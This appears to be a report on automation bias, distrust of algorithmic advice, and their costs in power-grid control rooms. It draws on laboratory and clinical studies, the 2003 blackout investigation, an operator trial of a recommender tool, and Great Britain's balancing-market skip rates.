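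The evidence for the first half of the loop, in which success breeds carelessness, is weaker. Students should have made more errors after a longer run of good advice. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five right ones and 3 of 22 after twenty. This difference is the opposite of what the loop predicts and could easily be due to chance. Experience of failure had a clearer effect. Of the students who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 of 44 accepted the wrong one at the end, against 9 of 44 of the others. Their trust took about 20 right diagnoses to recover, but they checked almost everything throughout. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such habits form over months and years, so an experiment lasting a few hours may have been too short to show success making people careless.

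An aid's reliability may also change how people use its advice. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) had people judge whether aircraft were in conflict in a simulated air traffic control task, with an aid that was right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. He analysed their choices and response times with a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. The less reliable aid mostly influenced how people judged what they saw. With the more reliable aid, people counted the advice as evidence, so they were part of the way to a decision before they had judged the aircraft. This is a good strategy when the advice is right, but people who overruled wrong advice took longer than people who reached the same answer with no aid.

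### Evidence from radiologists

Radiologists are a better comparison for experienced operators than students, who might rely on an aid because they know little about the task. Like operators, radiologists make consequential judgements from ambiguous data. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for all of the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

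| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures do not show how much harm an AI system would do in a clinic. The system was simulated, and no patient depended on the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, says that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice. Radiologists without advice might have scored below 80 per cent on these images, in which case the wrong suggestions lowered scores by less than the gap suggests.

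The system's high error rate could have affected the result in either direction. The system made many more errors than a good one would, but this also gave the radiologists more chances to notice that it was unreliable. They might be less prepared for an error from a system that fails once in several hundred cases.

Other specialists have been better at resisting wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports how nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63 per cent. Each of these groups made only 30 such readings, too few to establish that experts are immune. An expert can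 check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas choosing a category for a whole mammogram leaves more room for doubt. If that explains the difference, an experienced operator should find it easier to resist a false warning about one power line than a bad plan for an entire region.

Specialists too can miss problems that an AI fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The sample of readers was small and the set contained an unusually high number of AI errors, but the readers made the same kind of omission error that Skitka found in students.

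People may also defer to other people in much the same way. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. So a control room shouldn't assume that operators would check a wrong plan more closely if it came from a respected colleague than if it came from the software.

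### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no direct test of it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 do show that people follow wrong advice from these systems.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) assessed breast-imaging cases with a language model's estimate of the cancer risk. They chose the right next step in 84.0 per cent of assessments when the estimate was right and 67.3 per cent when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Residents early in their training accounted for most of the decline, and advanced residents were largely unaffected. The drop is much smaller than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but the participants and cases differed, so the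 comparison is weak evidence of whether language models are safer advisers.

The people who benefit most from AI advice are also the most exposed to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of that benefit. In a control room, an assistant might therefore help the newest operators most on ordinary days and mislead them most when it is wrong.

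Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily protect people from over-reliance either. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Since every physician had been trained, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

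*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 77 participants completed three tasks with a language model into which the researchers had inserted plausible false information. People who adopted little of the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the model's response and then work more independently. People who adopted a lot of it kept going back to the response throughout the task. Careful reading may not be what protected the first group, since people who know more about a subject may also find it easier to work alone.

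The effort needed to correct an error also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. If an operator can accept a plan with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the software adds to over-reliance.

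### The missing alarms of August 2003

None of these experiments involved grid operators, but the official investigation of a major blackout documents an omission error in a grid control room. The blackout, on 14 August 2003, cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report in April 2004. The software at fault was an ordinary alarm program that did not use AI or make recommendations.

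FirstEnergy operated the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. At 14:14 the program that sounded alarms and listed them on its operators' screens stopped working, and none of the operators noticed. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, phoned about a high-voltage line between the two grids that had disconnected and reconnected a few minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm about it. Shortly after 15:00, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the equipment in response to a server failure, but the alarms still didn't work. The staff didn't ask the operators whether the alarms had come back.

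Between 15:05 and 15:42 three of the area's 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its limit, but FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. After each failure more power moved to the remaining lines, as contingency analysis would have predicted, but the operators heard no alarm and did not realise how weak the grid had become. They did not discuss the alarm problem with the computer staff until around the time of the third failure. The Task Force concluded that at 15:46 cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout. Nobody did so, and at 16:06 another major line overloaded and disconnected, after which the failures spread far beyond Ohio.

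Missing alarms were only one cause of the 2003 blackout. The Task Force also blamed poor tree-trimming, FirstEnergy's inadequate understanding of its own grid and weak support from the organisations meant to oversee the wider region. It is also not obvious that the operators were complacent early in the afternoon. On nearly every other day, a quiet alarm screen meant that nothing serious had changed, so they had good reason to rely on it. The argument that they were complacent is stronger for the period after the phone calls started. AEP's information did not depend on FirstEnergy's computers, and its call was evidence that something had happened without triggering an alarm.

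A recommendation tool can create the same problem. If its panel is empty, either the tool has found no congestion or it has stopped running. An operator who can't tell which may assume there is no congestion when the tool has stopped. A timestamp showing when the tool last completed a calculation would help, provided the operator notices when it stops updating.

### A plan built on an outdated line status

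The following example is hypothetical because no comparable public investigation describes an operator who caused a blackout by carrying out a machine's bad switching plan. Power reaches a town and the area beyond it over three identical lines, each with a safe limit of 100 megawatts. Together they carry 90 megawatts. A crew takes one line out of service for repairs, but a communication fault has frozen the signals from that line, so the grid model still shows it in service and carrying 30 megawatts.

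Early in the afternoon, the tool recommends closing a coupler to relieve congestion elsewhere, which would send another 100 megawatts along this route. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all this power stays on the route if a line fails.

| Megawatts on each working line | In the model | On the real grid |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switching | 30 | 45 |
| Before the switching, if a line fails | 45 | 90 |
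| After the switching | 63 | 95 |
| After the switching, if a line fails | 95 | 190 |

The plan is safe in the model because no line exceeds 100 megawatts even after a fault, but it moves the real grid from a safe state to a dangerous one. If the operator reruns the contingency analysis, the plan will pass again because the analysis uses the same wrong line status.

The operator has evidence against the plan. Before the switching, the meters on the two remaining lines show 45 megawatts when the model predicts 30, and the maintenance log lists the repair. An operator who has stopped comparing meters with the model won't see the difference. Another might open the meter page out of habit and not register the numbers. A third might notice the difference and attribute it to a bad meter, which is a reasonable guess in a control room where meters often fail. Each of them closes the coupler and makes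 a commission error.

Afterwards each line carries 95 megawatts, just under the limit, so no overload alarm sounds. The commission error now leads to an omission error, because the operator sees no alarm and assumes the plan has worked. If no line fails that afternoon, the crew finishes, the line they were working on returns to service and nobody discovers the mistake. But if lightning disconnects one of the two lines, the other has to carry nearly twice its limit. The operator may have only minutes to reduce the flow before that line disconnects too, and would first have to work out why the screen still shows power on a line the crew has switched off.

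Control rooms can catch this kind of mistake with a state estimator, software that checks all the measurements against one another and against the model to find readings that don't fit. In this example, it should detect that the flows into the area don't add up. But the state estimator also depends on correct line statuses. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the Midwest ISO, which was responsible for monitoring reliability in FirstEnergy's region, could not get a usable result from its state estimator for much of the time, partly because its model showed a disconnected line as in service. That failure at least produced an obvious mismatch, whereas a recommender that turns the same wrong status into a plausible plan gives the operator less warning.

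### Whether operators lose the skill to work without the tool

An operator who catches a bad plan must then find a better one, possibly under time pressure and without help. Operators could plausibly lose this ability if software does the planning every day, and many people worry that they will, but there is little evidence for this.

Manzey and colleagues looked for such a loss in the first of their 2012 experiments by taking the aid away for a final block. Students who had used it diagnosed faults as accurately as they had before getting it, and faster. Those who had received only diagnoses or suggested actions also got better at keeping the oxygen level stable by hand, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it appeared after no more than two hours with the aid. It looks more like missed practice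 than the loss of an established skill.

Long-term evidence comes from medicine. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI, before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. The 6-point drop has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

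Other explanations remain, however. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so differences in patients or season between the two periods may have affected the result. The doctors may also have put less effort into examinations without the AI, which they could reverse. Sánchez found no other study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it, and calls this result an early signal.

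Neither study is very close to grid operation. The students had learned their task the day before, and finding adenomas depends on continuous visual attention. An operator who plans switching needs to remember how a particular region behaves, which solutions worked last time and which substations cause trouble. This knowledge might last for years, or it might quickly become outdated as new solar parks change the flows. New operators who train with the tool from the first day may never learn to plan without it.

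Skill loss would also weaken operators' checks, since operators who no longer know what a sensible plan for the region looks like will catch fewer errors. A system operator could measure skill loss by asking its operators to solve a few past congestion problems by hand before the tool goes live, then repeating the test a year later with problems of equal difficulty. It would also need to test a group that had not yet received the tool, or its results would raise the same doubts as the Polish study.

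## How distrust of advice develops and what it costs

Suppose a tool recommends opening two couplers tomorrow morning, and four operators reject the plan. One saw a plan from the same tool fail last week. Another has run this region for twenty years and prefers her own solution. The third no longer reads the tool's messages because it keeps warning of overloads that never happen. The fourth objects that the plan disconnects customers, which the company's procedures allow only as a last resort.

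The log would show the same click for all four, but they need different remedies. Fewer false warnings would restore trust only for the operator who is tired of them, and nobody should persuade an operator to disconnect customers needlessly. Most research on these causes comes from studies of students and online workers, with one small trial in a replica control room and one small survey of working grid operators.

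### After the machine makes a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people respond when they see a machine err. In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to forecast the class percentile of real former students. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

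One group made 15 practice forecasts about students and learned the true result after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was better than the participants but far from perfect. In the group that saw both, it missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants missed by 27. People who had watched the model were still less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts. It also happened when online participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which the model's average error was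 about half of theirs.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and participants then saw how often it was far off. Those who saw only the model's errors could also suppose that they would do better themselves. Participants who saw both the model's errors and a person's had less reason to lose confidence. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of them saw the model outperform the person, but even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one.

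An operator who reacts like this may never find out that she was wrong to reject the advice, since she sees only how her own plan turns out. The students in the life-support simulation regained their trust, but they kept checking the diagnoses and could see that the diagnoses were right. An operator would need replays showing how the plans she rejected would have turned out to get similar evidence.

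### Expecting a machine to be perfect

One explanation for the harsh reaction is that people expect a machine to make no mistakes, so a single error hurts its reputation more than the same error would hurt a colleague's. Psychologists call this expectation the perfect-automation schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the schema and reports that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, as Skitka's students did. Errors on easy tasks damage trust more than errors on hard ones because people notice them more readily. An operator might therefore forgive a tool for misjudging a storm, but not for proposing to switch a line that has been out of service for days.

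Warning people that a tool is fallible may not correct their estimates of its reliability. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, although the true figure was 75 per cent for everyone. People who were told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated the aid's reliability, and those who were told 90 per cent were more accurate. This does not justify exaggerating an aid's reliability, because another experiment in the review found that people with high expectations react more strongly when an aid's performance changes.

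Operators can also be right to judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's. An operator who misreads a number today will probably read it correctly tomorrow, whereas software with a wrong line limit in its model will make the same mistake whenever that limit affects a plan. One bad plan can therefore justify rejecting every plan that depends on the same data until someone has found the cause, but it doesn't justify rejecting plans for the other end of the country. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs to know why the plan failed.

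### People who prefer the machine

Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them a suggested figure and let them revise their guess. Everyone saw the same figure, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced it and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved towards the advice:

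weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people estimating a weight moved an average of 45% of the way toward advice they believed came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way when they believed it came from other people. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, or 45%. People also relied more on advice they believed came from an algorithm when they forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

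These findings conflict less with those of Dietvorst and colleagues than the titles suggest, because the participants in Logg's experiments never saw the algorithm err. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model's record either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline-passenger task with 403 people, none of whom saw the model's record. The model was chosen by 88 per cent when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66 per cent when it was their own.

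People therefore seem to trust a machine fairly readily at first and to lose that trust when they see it make mistakes, especially if they could do the job themselves. If operators behave the same way, a new tool's popularity in its first weeks is a poor guide to how they will treat it after its first obvious failure.

Trust also depends on the task. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations to software's for books, films and jokes. Operators will probably trust software more on whether a line is overloaded, because that is a question of fact. They may trust it less on which of several safe plans to choose, because that is partly a matter of preference, such as how much margin to keep or which equipment to spare.

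### Confidence in one's own skill

Experts may discount advice whoever gives it. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 US national security professionals, whose jobs involve more forecasting. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. The online workers relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, which made their forecasts less accurate. Likewise, an operator who rejects most of the software's plans might also reject most of her colleagues' suggestions, though only her responses to the software are logged.

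People who become more confident in themselves can use advice less, even when their confidence in the machine stays the same. In their second experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than within 5. These participants rated the model about as highly as the others did, but they rated themselves higher (3.2 against 2.7 on a five-point scale) and chose the model less often. Zhang and colleagues cite similar results from other tasks. People ignored advice particularly in familiar settings, and the difference between their trust in a system and their confidence in themselves was a good predictor of whether they gave it control or kept control themselves.

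Such confidence isn't always a fault, because an operator who knows a region well may have good reasons to overrule a tool. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. Letting the operator adjust the tool's plans is one way to use both her knowledge and the tool's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

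### Warnings that cry wolf

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Even an accurate tool can cause distrust if real problems are rare. For example, software might check the grid every five minutes, or 288 times a day, with a real problem present at two of those checks. If it detects 95 per cent of the problems and gives a false warning at 5 per cent of the other checks, it is right 95 per cent of the time. On an average day it would produce 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true warnings and 286 × 0.05 = 14.3 false ones, so only 12 per cent of its warnings would be true.

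If only 12 per cent of warnings are true, an operator who expects the next one to be false is well calibrated, but she may still be wrong to ignore it. If an unattended problem costs £200,000, ignoring a warning carries an expected loss of £24,000, far more than a check costs. But checking 16 warnings a day at ten minutes each would take more than two and a half hours, and if she checks only some of them, she may skip a true one.

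The developers could make the tool warn less readily. If it then gave false warnings in only 1 per cent of the uneventful checks and detected 80 per cent of the problems, 36 per cent of its warnings would be true. But it would miss four problems every ten days instead of one, and operators who had come to rely on it to warn them would probably miss those problems too.

The evidence from grid control rooms is indirect. An operator in Svensson's thesis complained that the control system gives many different events the same priority, which makes it hard to know what to react to. If most alarms need no action, operators may learn to ignore them even if they are true, just as they would learn to ignore false ones.

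### Deciding in a hurry

Under time pressure, an operator may accept an AI's plan because she has no time to make her own, or reject it because she has no time to read it. Zhang and colleagues cite a review that found more reliance on automation under high time pressure, but add that more reliance doesn't necessarily improve performance.

Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested the effect of time pressure in two laboratory experiments in which people searched X-ray images of luggage for either 9 or 4.5 seconds. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and others had a less reliable one. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, the shorter time worsened performance with or without an aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter time harmed only the people who worked alone. In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than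 the aid would have done alone, so time pressure did not stop people from underusing good advice.

A grid operator may need several minutes to read a switching plan, unlike a luggage screener, who gets one verdict about one picture. In a control room, advice saves time only if the operator can read and check it faster than they could solve the problem by hand.

### One engineer and a weak recommender

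Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States studied rejected advice in a setting much closer to a grid operator's job. They describe the trial in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) and a companion paper by Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022). The tool, an early prototype called ACAT, recommended fixes for problems found by contingency analysis. It compared the state of the grid with known stable states and worked out steps to reach one. A neural network then checked whether the steps would cause new problems, and a large monitor displayed the steps as text.

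The trial had only one participant, partly because the pandemic made operators hard to recruit. He was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew control-room operation, but he was not a serving operator. After a training session, he solved seven problems in a replica control room, each with and without ACAT on different days. The problems used a standard test grid with 118 buses, the connection points that represent substations in the model. He could follow, change or ignore the advice, and he always had a paper manual of procedures.

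After each run he rated either ACAT or the procedures from 1 to 5 on five aspects of trust: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith that it would cope with untested situations, and personal attachment. In five of the seven problems, ACAT's average ratings were between 1.7 and 2.3, and the procedures' were between 3.0 and 3.3. In the first problem after training, though, he had rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as the procedures'. These ratings of ACAT fell quickly in the next problem and then stayed low.

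ACAT brought no reliable gain in performance. The engineer solved four of the problems exactly once with it and once without it:

| Problem | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Disruption without ACAT | Disruption with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line overloads (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Voltage collapse at several substations (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse across a region (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
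| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The disruption score combines the number of switching actions with the size of the changes in generation, so a lower score is better. With ACAT, he was slower on three of the four problems and caused more disruption on three. But he happened to work on all four with ACAT first, so he already knew each problem when he worked on it alone.

In a fifth problem, the loss of a transformer, he worked first without ACAT and then with it. He took longer with ACAT, 918 seconds against 468, but his disruption score improved from 369 to 182. The researchers conclude that ACAT objectively helped him, although he did not trust it. Practice may explain part of the gain, since his score also improved, to 285, when he repeated the problem without ACAT.

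In the interviews he gave reasons for his distrust. ACAT identified substations by bus number, whereas operators know them by name, so he had to translate every recommendation before he could use it. It proposed cutting off customers too often and raising generation too rarely. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations, both common remedies. He said interpreting its advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it.

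Much of this looks like sound judgement, because he managed all seven problems without cutting off any customers, which the manual allowed only for the most serious voltage problems, when a collapse was possible. He also felt that he had seen too little of ACAT to judge its reliability, and relying on written procedures is a sensible response to that uncertainty. But neither paper reports how ACAT's plans would have scored if he had carried them out unchanged, so it is unclear whether he also showed algorithm aversion.

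He also trusted his own judgement too much at least once. In the regional voltage problem with ACAT, he found a set of actions in the study simulator that cleared every violation. He then left one out on the console that stood in for the real grid because he was confident he didn't need it, and some violations remained.

Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that making such a tool more transparent may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should also improve its performance. Showing substation names would be an easy fix, but building in operators' preferred order of remedies would be harder. Developers should not copy every local habit, since a plan that departs from usual practice may be better. Before rejecting such a plan, an operator needs to know whether it breaks a safety rule or only differs from usual practice.

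The trial shows little about today's tools, because ACAT handled only one grid with a fixed layout and was rated 3 out of 9 for technical readiness.

### What Nordic operators think of their tools

The most recent evidence from working operators comes from *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, September 2026), which reports a questionnaire answered by 15 people who worked for Nordic system operators. They regarded automation as essential in an increasingly volatile grid, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills it would require. Bad experiences with outdated systems and too many tools contributed to their hesitation.

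Svensson's 2025 thesis gives details from what appears to be the same survey. Twelve of the 15 agreed that more automated tools would make their work more efficient, and nine were optimistic about introducing them. But nine were dissatisfied with the tools they already had, and only four were satisfied. Six thought their current tools helped their job performance, and six thought they didn't.

Their comments suggest why people who want automation might still reject a particular tool. One wrote that tools often go into use before anyone has fully tested them, and another that bugs take too long to fix. A third thought operators would accept more automation if it were more reliable, and described how frustrating it is when a complicated system gives wrong answers or stops working just when they depend on it. These operators have seen tools fail, much like the people who watched the forecasting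 model, and don't seem averse to machines in general.

The survey's fifteen respondents can't represent the whole profession. Nobody knows how many people received the questionnaire, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Because the survey measured only attitudes, it can't show how often these operators reject good advice.

### What rejecting good advice costs

The most direct cost is dearer dispatch. Say an operator turns down a sound switching plan and relieves the congestion by redispatch instead. For four hours she has a power station near the customers produce 50 megawatts more, at £110 per megawatt-hour, while a cheaper one on the other side of the congestion produces 50 megawatts less, which saves £60 per megawatt-hour. The extra cost is

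50 × 4 × (£110 − £60) = £10,000

while the switching would have cost almost nothing. These prices are invented, but the control room in Great Britain offers field data on cheaper options that operators rejected. An operator who refused every switching plan would also forgo the large savings in redispatch that Fuxjäger and colleagues found in their simulations.

Rejecting good advice can also delay relieving an overload. The manual in the ACAT trial allowed 15 minutes to correct a dangerously low voltage. An operator who spends four minutes reading a good plan, rejects it and takes ten more to work out her own has one minute left to act. If she had accepted the plan, she would have had eleven. In the transformer problem, the engineer took 918 seconds with ACAT, slightly more than 15 minutes and about twice as long as his first attempt without it. He spent some of that time on extra checks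 of the recommendation.

Finally, distrusted advice adds to the workload, because the operator has to deal with the recommendation and still solve the problem. The engineer wore a heart monitor, since the interval between heartbeats varies less when people work harder mentally. In several problems the readings suggested a higher mental load with ACAT, although he rated his workload about the same with and without it. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 36 students took longer to sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right only half the time than with no aid.

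The extra work will matter more as decisions become more frequent. One Nordic operator wrote that everything will have to be automated because people can't repeat their current manual tasks every 15 minutes. An operator who distrusts the balancing software and reworks its result by hand in every trading period would do so 96 times a day, up from 24 when periods lasted an hour.

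## Dispatch out of price order in Great Britain's control room

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) publishes a monthly figure for how often operators in Great Britain's control room choose a more expensive action when a cheaper one is available. Battery owners watch this figure closely. According to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*, leading developers claimed in a 2024 open letter that NESO was ignoring their batteries in favour of more expensive gas plants.

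The figure comes from real decisions by working operators, but it is not a reliable measure of algorithm aversion. Operators choose more expensive actions for many reasons, and sometimes because the software recommended them.

### Two batteries and a skip

Owners of power stations and batteries tell NESO how much they plan to produce, and post prices for raising output (offers) or lowering it (bids). Operators choose among these offers and bids in a market called the Balancing Mechanism. NESO explains in *Skip rates* that a *skip* occurs when the control room gives an instruction at a higher price than an alternative it could have used.

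Suppose an operator needs 4 megawatt-hours more over the next five minutes. Battery A offers 4 at £90 each and battery B offers 4 at £110. The operator takes 1 from A and 3 from B. The cheapest solution was to take all 4 from A, so 3 megawatt-hours of A's offer count as skipped. The skip rate is the skipped volume divided by the volume the operator accepted:

3 ÷ 4 = 75 per cent

and the extra cost is 3 × (£110 − £90) = £60.

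Nothing in this calculation depends on what the software recommended. If the operator takes everything from one battery, there are four possible cases:

| Software recommends | Operator instructs | Skip? | Advice rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cheaper) | A | No | No |
| A (cheaper) | B | Yes | Yes |
| B (dearer) | B | Yes | No |
| B (dearer) | A | No | Yes |

The skip rate counts every case in which the operator instructs B, including the one where she followed the software's advice. It leaves out the case where she rejected a recommendation to use B. The rate could therefore be high in a control room where everybody followed the software and low in one where everybody ignored it.

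The software's recommendation of B might be sound. Suppose the grid will need another 4 megawatt-hours this evening, when B will be unavailable and the only alternative to A is a gas plant at £200. Using A now and the gas plant later costs 4 × £90 + 4 × £200 = £1,160. Using B now and A in the evening costs 4 × £110 + 4 × £90 = £800. Skipping A now saves £360, but the method still counts it as a skip because it treats each five-minute period separately.

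### What NESO leaves out of the count

Operators could not have used many of the cheap offers on the list, so NESO removes these in stages before it calculates the rate. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a set of slides from a January meeting with the industry, includes the volumes left at each stage. The percentages in the last column are calculated from those volumes.

| Stage | What NESO removes | Accepted (GWh) | Skipped (GWh) | Skipped as share of accepted |
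|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 22,600 | 14,500 | 64% |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms, which can't raise the wind | 22,600 | 12,200 | 54% |
| 2 | Plants that need very long notice, and volume behind a constraint | 12,300 | 6,600 | 54% |
| 3 | Actions that operators tagged as serving the network, not the energy balance | 8,900 | 4,300 | 48% |
| 4 | Volume that would mean reversing an earlier instruction | 8,900 | 4,200 | 47% |
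| 5 | Plants with notice or minimum running times of 31 minutes or more, and pumped storage that would have to pass through zero output | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 6 | Plants providing mandatory frequency response, or moved into position to provide it | 3,800 | 1,400 | 37% |

(A constraint is a limit on the power that can flow between two parts of the grid. Plants providing frequency response adjust their output automatically when the frequency moves, so they need to keep some capacity free.)

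The share falls from 64 to 37 per cent although the operators' decisions are the same throughout. The choice of denominator changes the figure even more. NESO calculates its headline "post-system-action" rate as a share of only the actions taken to balance energy. Dividing the 2,000 gigawatt-hours skipped at stage 5 by everything the control room accepted would give about 9 per cent.

### The advice on the operator's screen

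NESO is replacing its dispatch software in steps, so operators work with old and new tools side by side. The older system, SORT, gives optimised advice on which units to instruct. A unit is a power station, a battery or a group of small plants that receives instructions as one. SORT divides the units into zones such as North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage, and each unit belongs to only one. According to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document*, the zones keep the workload manageable and suit the algorithm, and their borders do not follow the grid's constraints. An operator could therefore take the cheapest unit in the South zone, as advised, and still skip a cheaper one available in the Battery zone.

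The newer system, the Open Balancing Platform, went live in December 2023. It optimises instructions to batteries and small units and can send hundreds of them with a single command. NESO reports that between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347 per cent and the volume by 425 per cent. The battery fleet was also growing, so the platform accounts for only part of the increase. But the increase suggests that operators had passed over many batteries because instructing them one by one took too long. Small batteries may need a dozen instructions to match the output a large gas plant provides with one. Swissgrid's operators had similarly found its Optimizer too slow to use.

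Operators also have a monitor that shows skips almost as they happen, and a look-ahead tool that shows which units to instruct to keep skips low. Advice that minimises skips in each five-minute period can conflict with advice that minimises cost over a day, and an operator who gets both would then have to reject one.

### The rate since January 2025

For all technologies together, at stage 5, NESO's *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (2026) contains these monthly rates:

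| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% |

NESO credits better tools, which help operators follow the price order and see skips. The rate then rose to 35 per cent in June 2026 and 39 per cent in July, only 2.4 percentage points below July 2025. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) suggests that operators may have committed slower plants early and kept batteries in reserve for flexibility, then skipped the batteries when conditions changed.

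NESO's target for the first half of 2026 was an average skip rate of 30 per cent at stage 5. Dyke (2026), in *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, described it as a short-term goal and declined to set separate targets for each technology. The actual average was 31 per cent, down from 41 per cent a year earlier. NESO estimates from a simplified analysis that the rate can't fall below about 21 per cent, partly because minimising total cost sometimes requires dispatching out of price order.

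ESS News reports an average skip rate for batteries of 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 38 per cent in the first half of 2026. A battery skip rate can be calculated in two ways. NESO's technology-specific rate is the share of in-merit battery volume that operators skipped. Volume is "in merit" if it belongs to the cheapest set that would have met the need. The relative rate divides the skipped battery volume by the in-merit volume of all technologies. For bids in July 2026, the technology-specific rate was 44 per cent and the relative rate was about 30 per cent.

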